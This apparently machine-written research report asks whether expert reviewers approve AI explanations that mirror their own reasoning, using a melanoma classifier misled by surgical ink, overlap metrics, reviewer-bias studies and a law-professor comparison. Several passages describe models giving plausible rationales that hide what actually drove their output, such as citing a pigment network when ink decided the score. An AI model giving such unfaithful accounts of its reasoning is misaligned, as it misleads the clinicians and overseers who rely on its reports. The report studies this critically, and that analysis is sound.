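# Do expert reviewers reward explanations that mirror their own reasoning?

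## What an expert judges when grading a model's explanation

Developers ask professionals such as physicians, lawyers and analysts to grade the reasons AI systems give for their answers to questions in those fields. A high grade might mean that the reasons are good, that they match how the expert would have argued, or that they accurately report how the system reached its answer. Researchers on explainable AI have separate names for these qualities because an explanation can have one without another.

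Suppose a model checks photographs of moles for skin cancer. In one photograph, a surgeon has marked the skin beside the mole with violet ink, and the ink pushes the model's score over the threshold for melanoma. The model's written explanation cites an irregular pigment network (an uneven mesh of brown lines), which is what a dermatologist would cite, but doesn't mention the ink. The mole does have this network, and a biopsy finds melanoma.

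This case is partly real. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a test of a classifier approved in Europe as a medical device. The investigators photographed the same 130 moles with and without violet marker. The classifier wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 benign moles when the skin was clean and 58 when it was marked. After the investigators cropped out the ink, the false alarms fell to three. The classifier wrote no reasons, so the sentence about the pigment network was added for illustration.

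### Five properties of one rationale

An explanation is anything a system presents as the reasons for its output, such as a text, a list of features or a highlighted region of an image. A rationale is an explanation in ordinary language. Many language models write step-by-step text, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and reviewers often read that as an explanation too. Approval is a reviewer's favourable verdict on an explanation, whether a high rating, a preference over an alternative or a sign-off.

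A dermatologist has several reasons to approve the pigment-network rationale. The model's answer is correct. The rationale is sound, because dermatologists consider an irregular network a good reason to suspect melanoma, whatever drove the model's score. It also resembles her own reasoning, since she would have given the same reason, and it is plausible, meaning that it convinces her. It lacks only faithfulness, which is accuracy about what produced the model's answer, because the model was responding to the ink.

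Correctness also differs from answer agreement, where the model and the reviewer reach the same conclusion for any reason, because both can be wrong. Researchers who find that doctors trust a model more when it shares their diagnosis have measured the effect of answer agreement, not the effect of explanations.

Reviewers can easily confuse whether an explanation is sound with whether it resembles their own reasoning, because a competent reviewer's reasons are usually sound. But competent reviewers can give different reasons for the same case. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) had clinicians diagnose magnified images of moles and pick their reasons from a fixed list. The researchers then scored each pair of clinicians who had seen the same image by dividing twice the number of shared reasons by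 the total number the two had given, so identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. The average was 0.28. Some of the disagreement may come from pairs who made different diagnoses, but an explanation that copied one clinician's reasons exactly would still often look unfamiliar to another.

An expert's stated reasons may not accurately reflect how the expert decided. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated. An explanation that resembles a reviewer's reasoning therefore matches the reasons the reviewer would state, which may differ from how the reviewer actually reached the diagnosis.

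The table shows variations of the case, and every mole in it has an ink mark. A blue-white veil, a hazy film over part of a mole, is a recognised sign of melanoma.

| What drove the answer, and what the rationale cites | Correct answer | Sound | Resembles the reviewer's reasons | Plausible to the reviewer | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink drove it; the rationale cites an irregular network that is present; the mole is a melanoma | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
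| Ink drove it; the rationale cites the ink; the mole is a melanoma | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| An irregular network drove it; the rationale cites the network; the mole is benign | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A blue-white veil drove it; the rationale cites the veil, which the reviewer would not have mentioned; the mole is a melanoma | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown | Yes |
| Ink drove it; the rationale cites an irregular network, but the network is regular and the reviewer has misread it too; the mole is benign | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

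Experts would rightly dislike the rationale that cites the ink, since ink is no evidence of cancer. But it is the only rationale in the table that would lead a hospital straight to the fault. If the grading form had a single box for "quality of explanation", experts would give this rationale a low mark and the misleading pigment-network rationale a high one.

A faithful explanation of a real classifier's verdict would often be unwelcome to an expert. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five skin-cancer classifiers. They generated pairs of near-identical images that a classifier scored on opposite sides of its threshold, and two dermatologists described how the images in each pair differed. Three of the five classifiers relied partly on irregular pigment networks, as dermatologists do. The audit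 also identified hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and the pinkness of the whole image as influences. To test the effect of pinkness, the researchers shifted the colours of 20,260 images. Making the images pinker led one classifier to label more of them benign and another to label more of them malignant. A complete and faithful explanation of either classifier's verdicts would have to mention the tint of the photograph.

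The same audit includes a real case like the benign mole in the third row. One classifier flagged a harmless lesion partly because of its irregular network, and the dermatologists on the team wrote that they would have biopsied it for the same reason. Good reasons sometimes lead to wrong answers, so a reviewer who marks the rationale down after learning the outcome is grading the answer rather than the reasoning.

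### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that natural language processing researchers kept conflating plausibility and faithfulness, which earlier authors had already distinguished. By plausibility they mean how convincing an explanation is to people, and by faithfulness how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. One of their examples is a system with an extra component that writes explanations, trained on explanations written by people. This training rewards text that looks like a good explanation, without checking what the main model did. A component trained on dermatologists' notes would write "irregular pigment network" next to many melanoma diagnoses simply because dermatologists do.

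Jacovi and Goldberg warn about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. Because the explanation has legal consequences, they argue, a plausible but unfaithful one "may be the worst-case scenario". They did not test this in an experiment with judges. Suppose the prediction depended on the defendant's postcode but the explanation cites earlier convictions. An absurd explanation would have put the judge on guard, but this one gives the judge a respectable reason to accept the prediction and leads the defence to contest the convictions instead of the postcode.

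They also make a stronger claim, that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness. They argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. The ink case supports them, because two models could print the same sentence about the pigment network when one model's score depends on the network and the other's depends on the ink. The dermatologist would read identical text and have no basis for grading it differently. Her grades can carry information about faithfulness only if faithful explanations tend to read differently from unfaithful ones.

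The argument has less force when reviewers can test the model as well as read its explanation. A dermatologist who wipes off the ink, takes a second photograph and sees the score drop has learned something about the explanation's faithfulness. Simulatability, which builds on this idea, is how well an explanation lets an observer predict the model's answers on altered inputs. Someone who believed the pigment-network rationale would wrongly predict that cleaning the skin wouldn't change the score. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) reports that explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often misled people in this way.

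Better user decisions do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights and would perform better, even though the highlights don't show what influenced the model. Similarly, a hospital could find that doctors diagnose more accurately when they see a model's rationales, and still not know whether any of those rationales described how the model reached its answer.

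They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. This seems right for the classifiers that DeGrave and colleagues audited. A rationale that mentioned the pigment network but omitted the pink tint would be partly faithful, and how much the omission mattered would depend on how much the tint had changed the score.

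Experts can misjudge highlighted images in the same way as text. Chanda and colleagues describe a dermatologist who sees that a model attended to the lower left of a mole, looks there, and finds a genuine warning sign. The dermatologist will assume that the model used it. But the same region may also contain a surgical skin mark, and the highlight doesn't show which of the two the model used.

### Overlap with human reasons as a score

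Many benchmarks score an explanation's plausibility by measuring how closely the model's reasons match the right reasons, as recorded by people in advance, without asking anyone whether the explanation is convincing. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven collections of texts, including film reviews, in which annotators had marked the passages that support the answer. Under one of their measures, a passage picked out by a model counts as a match if the words it shares with a human-marked passage make up more than half of all the words covered by either passage. They write that agreement with annotators bears on plausibility but does not establish that the model relied on those passages, and they propose a separate test for that.

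In *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* (2023), Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues scored highlighted images of 100 melanomas by their agreement with three clinical criteria: asymmetry, irregular border and uneven colour. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of such measures, includes under plausibility the requirement that an explanation resemble the rationale a human expert would choose as correct.

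For language models in medicine, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCaseReasoning*, turned the idea into a formula. They extracted the diagnostic reasons that clinicians had given in published case reports. If R is the set of reasons in a report and T the set in the model's chain of thought, the score for that case is

|R ∩ T| / |R|,

the share of the clinician's reasons that the model also gives. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the openly available models they tested, averaged 64%. Suppose a report on the inked mole listed an irregular network, several colours and a blue-white veil. A chain of thought that named the network and the colours would score two thirds. One that truthfully named the ink would score zero. A sound fourth reason that the clinician had left out would earn nothing, though it would cost nothing either: the authors chose a measure without a penalty for extra reasons because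 case reports are rarely exhaustive.

Overlap is reasonable to measure when the aim is to teach models clinical practice. After Wu and colleagues trained three smaller models on the clinicians' reasons, the models repeated more of those reasons and their diagnostic accuracy rose by a relative 29% on average, so the reasons evidently contain something useful. Using the overlap score to measure other properties is a problem. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) objects that such measures compare an explanation with prior knowledge that is independent of the model, and so can reveal nothing about the model's inner mechanism.

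A model trained to match human reasons may learn to give explanations that conceal the real basis for its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, invent a film review whose author enjoyed a documentary about Iran and was disappointed only that it was short. A model classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", and would classify it as positive if the word were "Hawaii". People avoid giving a country's name as a reason, so a model trained to imitate human highlights picks out "disappointed" instead. In the same way, a model could rely on the ink but highlight the pigment network.

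Overlap scores have a more basic problem when the question is what experts reward. If plausibility is defined as overlap with an expert's reasons, then explanations that resemble expert reasoning are more plausible by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. In this report, a plausible explanation is one that convinces its reader, and an overlap score is a measure of resemblance, usually to the reasoning of an annotator or a case report's author, who may reason quite differently from the reviewer.

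### Confirmation bias and automation bias

Two biases could raise an expert's approval of an explanation regardless of its quality. Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept something more readily when it fits one's existing beliefs. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) note in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, a study of pathologists, that automation bias includes both overlooking a problem that the system missed and following its wrong advice.

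When the model contradicts the expert, the two biases have opposite effects. Suppose the dermatologist has examined the inked mole and thinks it harmless, and the model then reports melanoma. Automation bias would lead her to defer to the model and order the biopsy, while confirmation bias would lead her to keep her opinion and look for faults in the rationale. If she had suspected melanoma from the start, either bias would lead her to accept the model's output. So would good judgement, because a second opinion that matches a competent first one is some evidence that both are right. Her approval when they agree could therefore come from either bias or from good judgement, and only cases of disagreement can distinguish the two biases.

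Some errors are also hardest to catch when the expert and the model agree. Rosbach and colleagues use the term "false confirmation" for cases where a person makes a mistaken judgement and an AI output makes the same mistake. In the last row of the table, for example, the dermatologist has misread a regular network as irregular, and the ink has raised the model's score. The rationale repeats her misreading, which seems to give it independent support.

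In these examples, confirmation bias concerns the diagnosis, but it could also affect how experts judge the reasons given for it. A dermatologist might agree that the mole is a melanoma and still mark down a rationale that cites the blue-white veil, because she would have cited the pigment network. Records of how often doctors follow a model's advice cannot show whether experts reward explanations that mirror their own reasoning in this way.

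### Where the judgements go, and a question to test

Expert judgement affects how AI models are tested, trained and used. Ten physicians annotated published case conferences for the benchmark in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025). Wu and colleagues trained models on clinicians' reasons. A dermatologist may read a model's rationale about a mole before deciding whether to operate. A preference for familiar reasoning would do different harm in each setting, from a skewed ranking of models to a missed cancer.

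An experiment could test whether experts, given two equally sound explanations for the same answer, approve more of the one closer to their own reasoning. Dermatologists would first diagnose a mole and write down their reasons, much as Chanda and colleagues had clinicians do before any AI support. Each would then see the model's diagnosis with a randomly chosen rationale that either matches the dermatologist's list or cites a different but equally good sign. Higher approval for the matching rationale would be an effect of resemblance. Someone other than the reviewer would have to confirm that the two rationales are equally sound, preferably from biopsy records, because a panel of colleagues may favour the same signs as the reviewer.

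Experts would give the same text the same grade however the model reached its answer, so testing whether they reward faithfulness requires another comparison. Researchers would have to collect many different explanations, alter the inputs to find out which were faithful, and check whether experts had approved those more often.

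## The view that experts approve what resembles their own thinking

One view of expert approval is that reviewers compare a model's rationale with their own reasoning because they can't compare it with what the model did and have no other standard. A dermatologist, for example, sees the image, the answer and a few sentences of reasons. She usually can't alter the photograph and watch the score change, and showing her the model's computation wouldn't help, because it is arithmetic on a vast quantity of learned numbers.

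The argument applies even to reviewers who are neither vain nor lazy. Suppose a reviewer is judging a rationale for removing a mole. The rationale cites an irregular pigment network, and the biopsy result is a week away. She can check the photograph for the network, but she can't tell from it whether the network was the right thing to mention, whether one sign is enough to justify surgery, or whether the rationale has left out something important. So she assesses the mole herself and sees how far the rationale agrees with her. A careful reviewer would do this more thoroughly than a careless one.

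In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg similarly write that someone who understands a model's steps will judge them by "how closely they fit the user's prior knowledge" of the correct steps, whether or not that person knows the right answer. They also describe one ordinary use of highlighted text, in which a reader trusts a model more when the highlights fall where the reader expected them.

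Researchers rely on the same comparison. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how the field evaluates explanations, describes the common practice of presenting a few, possibly cherry-picked, examples that look reasonable. *Unifying VXAI* lists agreement with human expectations as a goal, partly because it should make people more willing to accept explanations, but it states this as an aim rather than a finding.

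One objection is that experts can also judge an explanation against the guidelines and textbooks of their field. Defenders of the view can reply that each expert applies those standards through her own habits. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, clinicians chose their reasons from the same list, but the reasons they chose overlapped very little.

### Referees and an unwelcome result

Most of the evidence for this view comes from people judging other people's work. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent a fabricated manuscript to 75 referees of a behaviourist psychology journal. Behaviourists recommended rewarding children for schoolwork, but critics had begun to argue that rewards undermine a child's own interest in the task. The manuscript described an experiment on this question in which preschool children earned toys for solving puzzles. The experimenters then stopped giving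 toys and observed whether the children still played with the puzzles.

Every referee read the same introduction and method. In one version, the results favoured rewards. In another, Mahoney swapped the data of the rewarded children with those of children who were only given access to the puzzles, so the same curves counted against behaviourism. Sixty-seven referees replied. On a scale from 0 to 6, referees who saw the welcome results rated the method 4.2 on average, while those who saw the unwelcome results rated it 2.4. The average recommendation fell from 3.2 to 1.8, roughly from acceptance with revisions to between major revision and rejection.

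The most telling result came from a typing error in the method section, which said that eight children had been divided into groups of three, an impossibility. Only 25% of the referees given welcome results pointed this out, compared with 71% of those given unwelcome results. Edwards and Smith (1996) later proposed that people take arguments that suit their beliefs at face value and search the others for faults, which would fit this result.

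The experiment was small, with 12 to 14 referees in each group, and Mahoney inferred their beliefs from the journal they reviewed for. A larger trial also found uneven scrutiny, though with a different cause. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a digest from the European Association of Science Editors, summarises the trial, in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals found more errors in a paper when it reported no difference between treatments than when it reported a positive finding. The true effects may be smaller than these studies suggest. Discover magazine's account of a later, preregistered experiment notes that the few earlier studies with similar designs generally found larger effects than it did.

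A bigger problem with applying Mahoney's result to AI explanations is that his welcome and unwelcome manuscripts differed in their findings, so he measured something like agreement with the answer. Two other groups of referees read manuscripts closer to an AI rationale, with ambiguous data followed by a discussion section that argued for or against the behaviourist reading. If referees reward reasoning like their own, the behaviourist discussion should have earned higher recommendations. Manuscripts with that discussion instead received a lower average recommendation, 0.5 against 1.4, though the difference could easily be chance. Perhaps the referees disliked ambiguous data so much that no discussion could have changed their recommendation. Even so, the part of the experiment most like reviewing a rationale does not support the view.

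### Believers and sceptics judging the same evidence

Jonathan Koehler's *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993) addresses one weakness in Mahoney's design, which is that people who hold a belief may differ in other ways from people who don't. According to MacCoun's *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (1998), Koehler instilled weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues in graduate students in the sciences, then showed them studies of low or high quality. The students rated a study more favourably when it agreed with the belief he had given them, and this effect was larger when the belief was strong.

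The blogger ersby (2013), in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*, describes how Koehler then tested scientists with real commitments. He mailed reports of a hypothetical telepathy experiment to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom 38% and 30% replied. He varied the result and the quality of the procedure, for example how well the experimenters had separated the sender from the receiver. Both camps gave better ratings to reports whose results they believed. The effect looked larger among the sceptics, but the evidence for this difference is weak, as it was significant only at the ten per cent level. The low response rates add some doubt, since those who replied may have had the strongest opinions.

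In both of Koehler's studies, belief influenced broad judgments, such as the overall quality of the method, more than narrow ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. This matters for grading forms because approval of an explanation is usually a broad judgment.

Scientific training doesn't seem to remove the effect. Doebel and Hassani (2023), in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, report that beliefs influenced psychological scientists' evaluations of hypothetical findings more than they influenced undergraduates' evaluations. Yet only the scientists, who were graduate students and faculty, could tell when experimental results were weak.

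Koehler, like Mahoney, varied whether the conclusion was welcome. An older experiment by Lord and colleagues, which MacCoun also describes, shows how easily a judgment of the conclusion can be mistaken for a judgment of the reasoning. They recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it, and showed them two invented studies of whether it deters murder. One supporter praised the careful choice of states in a study that found deterrence. Another supporter, reading about the same design with the opposite result, criticized how the researchers had picked the states. Someone who saw only these comments would think the two students disagreed about research methods. An expert's comments on a model's rationale could mislead in the same way if the expert has already accepted or rejected the diagnosis.

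### Doctors who rate trainees against themselves

Research on medical teachers comes closer to the question because it concerns how a person works as well as what they conclude. In *Opening the black box of clinical skills assessment via observation* (Kogan, Conforti and colleagues, 2011), 44 American internists who supervise trainee doctors watched six consultations, four on video and two live. The trainees followed scripts written to show unsatisfactory, satisfactory or superior performance. After each consultation the internists filled in a nine-point rating form and explained their ratings in an interview.

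Many raters judged trainees against themselves, most often by comparing the trainee with how they believed they practised. One said of a trainee who had opened with bad news, "I would never do that." The researchers were struck by how often this happened, and they recommend that medical schools move raters from using themselves as the standard to using explicit criteria.

The internists also judged trainees in other ways. They compared the trainee with others at the same stage or with practising doctors, considered whether the patient would be safe, or relied on gut feeling. One used a standard checklist for depression. Many switched between methods within a single consultation. The study shows that experts do judge others against themselves, but not how much this changes the ratings, because the researchers coded interviews and did not count how often each method decided a rating.

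In a related study by Kogan, Conforti and colleagues (2010), 43 internists saw actors playing patients, and the actors scored them. The internists then rated videos of scripted trainees. Those who were better at taking a patient's history gave lower marks for interviewing, with a correlation of −0.49, so their own skill accounted for about a quarter of the variation in their marks. This would be expected if raters measure trainees against themselves, because a thorough interviewer would expect more of them, but also if skilled interviewers notice more real faults.

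### The familiar feature in the highlighted region

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, put the same worry in terms of images in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Some explanation methods colour the parts of a picture that most influenced a model's score. Rudin objects that such a map shows which parts of the picture the model uses but not how it uses them. In her example, the map explaining why a photograph might show a husky looks almost the same as the one explaining why it might show a flute, so the maps don't reveal what separates the two labels.

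Readers fill gaps in an explanation with their own reasoning, as the dermatologist in the previous section does when she finds a warning sign in the highlighted area and assumes that the model used it. Skin has so much detail that she will often find something familiar, and the explanation then seems good to her because she sees her own reason in it. Rudin's remedy is to build models whose actual computation people can read, so that experts find their own reasons only if the model uses them.

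People also infer hidden processes in other people. In one video that Kogan and colleagues used, a trainee asks a patient about his sexual history. One internist described the trainee as shy and speculated about a strict upbringing, while another said he wasn't shy at all. Many of the internists did not notice that they were making inferences.

### The case against rewarding plausibility

If readers approve explanations that resemble their own thinking, a developer who selects explanations for plausibility is selecting for that resemblance. Jin, Li and Hamarneh conclude in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) that researchers should stop using plausibility both to evaluate explanation methods and to optimise them. The usual overlap scores measure how closely a model's explanation matches a human one, as if the human one were the correct answer. But a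 dermatologist's reasons explain her own decision, and they would correctly explain a model's decision only if the model decided the same way, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

They also argue that optimising for plausibility produces misleading explanations that manipulate users, and that it stops people and models from making up for each other's weaknesses. In the ink case, training the model to cite the pigment network would raise its plausibility score, but the dermatologist would lose her cue to overrule it.

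Jacovi and Goldberg make an ethical argument based on the purpose of explanations. People explain things to teach, to check someone's understanding, to assign blame or to persuade. Jacovi and Goldberg classify plausibility under persuasion, as an incentive of the explainer and not a property of the explanation. A person who asks a model for its reasons wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right, so a system built to be plausible is designed for a different goal from its user's. When the answer is wrong, they say, the difference between these goals is the difference between an innocent mistake and an intentional lie. They conclude that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue.

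The argument holds even if the system has no intentions, as may be the case, and so can hardly be said to lie. The developer chose the training target and can foresee that it will make wrong answers more convincing. The argument is not an objection to explanations that merely happen to be plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg want the user to understand the model's steps first and then decide whether they make sense.

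They also object that requiring explanations to be plausible would make them seem less odd without making the model's decision any easier to understand. A highlight can be faithful and still useless, for instance if a system signals its answer through the position of the highlighted words and not their meaning. In one of their tests on film reviews, a second model given only the pattern of highlighting, and none of the words, predicted the first model's verdict 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Any reader would find such an explanation odd, which makes it tempting to require plausibility.

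### Judging a colleague and judging a machine

The precedents concern referees and trainee doctors, and an AI rationale differs from their work in ways that cut in both directions.

When a trainee cites an irregular network, a supervisor has some reason to think that the trainee looked at the network. The two have similar eyes and training, and people who give the same reasons have often, though not always, reached them in similar ways. A language model can produce the same sentence whatever drove its score. Judging explanations by their resemblance to one's own reasoning therefore works tolerably well with colleagues but is much less reliable with a model. This makes the habit more harmful if experts apply it to models, but it doesn't show that they do. They might be more wary of a machine because they don't expect it to think as they do. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that people keep such a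 distance, and cite a 1944 experiment in which viewers attributed emotions and intentions to animated shapes.

An AI explanation also makes two claims where a research paper makes one. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from the British healthcare AI research hub CHAI, warns clinicians that an explanation of a medical model concerns the model and not the world, and that readers may mistake the causes of a classification for causes of disease. A hospital wants a dermatologist to use her experience to judge "The network is irregular," which is a claim about the skin, but that experience has almost no bearing on "The irregular network raised the score," which is a claim about the software. Mahoney's and Koehler's findings carry over best to the claim about the skin. Koehler argued that weighing evidence against prior belief can be rational, and that argument applies to the claim about the skin but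 not to the one about the software.

The reviewers' motives also differ. Mahoney's referees were defending a school of psychology, and Koehler's sceptics and parapsychologists had taken sides in a public dispute, but few dermatologists have a comparable stake in the assessment of one mole. According to MacCoun, later researchers found the bias reliably among people with extreme attitudes but had difficulty reproducing it among moderates. The effect could be weak in routine cases and strong where a profession is split, for example over whether to operate on a borderline lesion.

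Ratings of people also reflect social pressures that reviewers don't face when rating a model. One of Kogan's internists gave sixes to avoid arguing with trainees about why the mark wasn't higher, and several worried about seeming unkind. Without these pressures, a reviewer's marks for a model might follow her own standard, whatever it is, more closely than her marks for a trainee do.

### Predictions that separate this view from its rivals

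One rival view is that experts approve explanations that are sound by the standards of their field. Another is that they approve explanations that faithfully report how the model decided. All three views can explain why a dermatologist approves a sound, faithful rationale that matches her own. To tell the views apart, an experimenter has to keep the model's answer the same throughout, which Mahoney and Koehler did not do, and look at cases where the dermatologist's reasoning differs from her colleagues' or from the textbook.

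The experiment proposed in the previous section, in which reviewers rank equally sound rationales for one diagnosis, would test this view. If reviewers approve what resembles their own thinking, a dermatologist who relied on the pigment network should prefer the rationale that cites it, and one who relied on a blue-white veil should prefer the rationale that cites the veil. If they apply a common professional standard, the notes they made beforehand should not predict their preferences. Experiments with dermatologists and on bail decisions have tested parts of this prediction.

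A clearer test is an expert whose practice differs from the guideline she knows. Suppose she can recite a checklist that includes the symmetry of the mole but rarely considers symmetry in practice. She should mark down a rationale that skips symmetry if she grades by the professional standard, but hardly notice the omission if she grades by her own habits.

The view also predicts which mistakes reviewers will miss. An experimenter could plant the same error, such as an impossible measurement, in two rationales for the same diagnosis, one following the reviewer's usual reasoning and the other a colleague's. Reviewers who apply the field's standard should catch the error equally often in both. If resemblance makes them less careful, they should miss it more often in the rationale that resembles their own reasoning, much as most of Mahoney's satisfied referees overlooked the error of putting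 eight children in groups of three.

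## The view that experts approve what meets a professional standard

A defender of expert review can accept that a dermatologist compares a model's rationale with her own reasoning and still deny that this is a bias. The dermatologist learned her reasoning from teachers and textbooks, and years of biopsy results have corrected it, so a rationale that agrees with it agrees with something fairly reliable. An accountant who checks a column of figures by adding it up again also compares someone else's work with her own, and people don't consider that a bias.

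Defenders of this view can add that experts learn most of their reasons from others. If dermatologists learn theirs through a common training, they should mostly approve the same rationales, and one dermatologist's approval would be a good guide to what the profession thinks.

### What a match is worth

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, makes the first part of this argument precise. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose that 70% of a model's rationales are sound. Sound ones match the dermatologist's own reasoning 60% of the time. Unsound ones match it 20% of the time, because she sometimes makes the same mistake as the model. The probability that a matching rationale is sound is then

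(0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.42 / 0.48 = 87.5%.

Out of 100 rationales, 48 match her reasoning, and 42 of those (87.5%) are sound. A rationale she hasn't yet compared with her own reasoning has a 70% chance of being sound, so she is right to trust a matching one more. A match raises the chance because sound rationales match three times as often as unsound ones. If she shared the model's mistakes so often that unsound rationales also matched 60% of the time, the chance would stay at 70% after a match.

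The same numbers show why she shouldn't rely on matching alone. Of the 52 rationales that don't match, 28 are sound, slightly more than half. If she approved only matching rationales, she would make 34 mistakes, rejecting those 28 and approving six unsound ones. If she approved everything, she would make 30. Approving only matching rationales might still be better where approving an unsound one does serious harm, since she would approve six of them instead of 30. But an expert who gives resemblance its proper weight would check an unfamiliar rationale further rather than reject it just for being unfamiliar.

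This complicates the experiment proposed earlier, in which reviewers compare equally sound rationales for one diagnosis. Reviewers who don't know that both are sound have a good reason to prefer the one that matches their own reasoning, as Koehler's argument about prior beliefs implies. The experiment could therefore find a preference for matching rationales without showing that the preference is a mistake. Researchers could tell some reviewers beforehand that both signs are present in the mole and that biopsy records support them equally. A match would then give those reviewers no further information about soundness, so any remaining preference for it would look like bias.

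The Bayesian argument doesn't extend to faithfulness. Suppose half of the model's rationales are faithful, and that faithful and unfaithful ones match the dermatologist's reasoning equally often, 48% of the time. Out of 100 rationales, 24 faithful ones and 24 unfaithful ones match, so a matching rationale has a 50% chance of being faithful, the same as before she read it. The result is the same for any other match rate, as long as both kinds of rationale share it.

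Faithful rationales may even match a dermatologist's reasoning less often than unfaithful ones, because a faithful rationale sometimes has to cite things that no dermatologist would, such as the tint of the photograph. If the rates were 40% and 56%, a match would lower the probability that a rationale is faithful from 50% to 42%.

### Law professors choosing between answers

Whether experts share a standard is a separate question, and law is a good field for studying it because lawyers can respect an argument whose conclusion they reject. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, recruited 16 contracts professors from 14 American law schools. The professors wrote questions of the kind that first-year students ask after class. Of the 40 that the researchers chose, ten concerned particular cases or code provisions, ten concerned doctrine, ten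 were hypotheticals and ten concerned policy. In one hypothetical, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz and revokes the offer through a bullhorn when the swimmers are halfway there. One policy question was why contract law disfavours punitive damages.

Each professor answered ten questions written by colleagues, spending about three minutes on each and avoiding research where possible. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions. NotebookLM could also look things up in the casebook the professors all teach from. The researchers told both systems to reply as a contracts professor would in office hours and to match the typical length of the professors' answers.

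The professors then judged pairs of unsigned answers, choosing the one they would rather give to a student. They could not declare a tie and never judged their own answers. They could also flag an answer as harmful to learning. Most judged between 150 and 200 pairs, and together they made 2,918 comparisons, some of them between the two systems.

On average the systems won 75.33% of their comparisons with professors. All 16 judges preferred the systems overall, though one chose them only 56% of the time. The least successful professor won 3% of comparisons with the systems, and the most successful won 51%. On average, 3.53% of the judges who assessed a system's answer flagged it as harmful, compared with 12.06% for a professor's answer. The averages for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%.

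Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* quotes co-author Sarath Sanga of Yale, who concludes that AI can meet "the latent professional standard that lawyers use to evaluate each other's arguments". That conclusion holds only if the professors shared a standard and based their votes on it.

### Did the professors agree more than chance would predict?

Salinas and colleagues tested for a common standard by measuring how often two judges who saw the same comparison between Gemini and a professor chose the same answer. The judges agreed 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on cases and code provisions, and about 65% on doctrine and on hypotheticals. These figures were higher than a minimum of |1 − 2p|, where p is the share of an answer pair's judges who preferred Gemini. The researchers describe this minimum as the agreement to expect if judges shared only a general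 liking for the model's answers, and they took the higher agreement as a sign of a shared professional standard.

But observed agreement can never fall below this minimum, whatever the number of judges or the split, so sixteen professors who voted by tossing coins would also have passed the test. Suppose four judges split two against two. Then p is 0.5 and the minimum is zero, but in two of the six pairs of judges, both made the same choice, so observed agreement is 33%.

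A more demanding comparison assumes that each judge picks Gemini's answer 75.92% of the time, which was its actual win rate, and otherwise votes at random. Two such judges would agree with a probability of

0.7592² + 0.2408² ≈ 63%.

The professors exceeded this by only two to five percentage points in three of the four categories, but by 14 points on policy questions. Defenders of a professional standard could take some encouragement from the larger gap, because looking up the answer helps least on policy questions. With only ten questions in each category, though, a few unusually weak answers could have produced much of the difference.

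Another of their analyses gives better evidence that the professors' judgments had something in common. For each judge, the researchers measured how well every other professor's answers had done among the remaining judges. Judges were more likely to choose a professor's answer over a system's when the other judges had also favoured that professor. If each judge had followed a purely private taste, the other judges' votes would not have predicted hers. Private taste also would not easily explain why one professor won 3% of the time and another 51%.

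The researchers also had a language model, Llama-4 Maverick, judge the same pairs, and it sided with the majority of professors about as often as the professor who did so most. They then used it to rank newer models, all of which ranked above the professors, with Claude Opus 4.7 first. Llama-4 Maverick's agreement with the majority is some evidence that the votes reflect something more general than one professor's habits. But the majority usually preferred the AI answer, so a judge that always chose the AI answer would also have agreed with them often.

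### Style, length and the judge's own answer

The professors might have shared a taste in writing rather than a standard for legal argument. Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of each answer: length, reading ease, organisation, nuance, references to legal authority, confidence, and use of questions and other teaching devices. They estimated how well differences in these features predicted the professors' choices. Length was the strongest predictor. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, on a logarithmic scale, had nearly double the odds of winning. Answers that were easier to read or used more teaching devices did worse, and the other four features had no clear effect.

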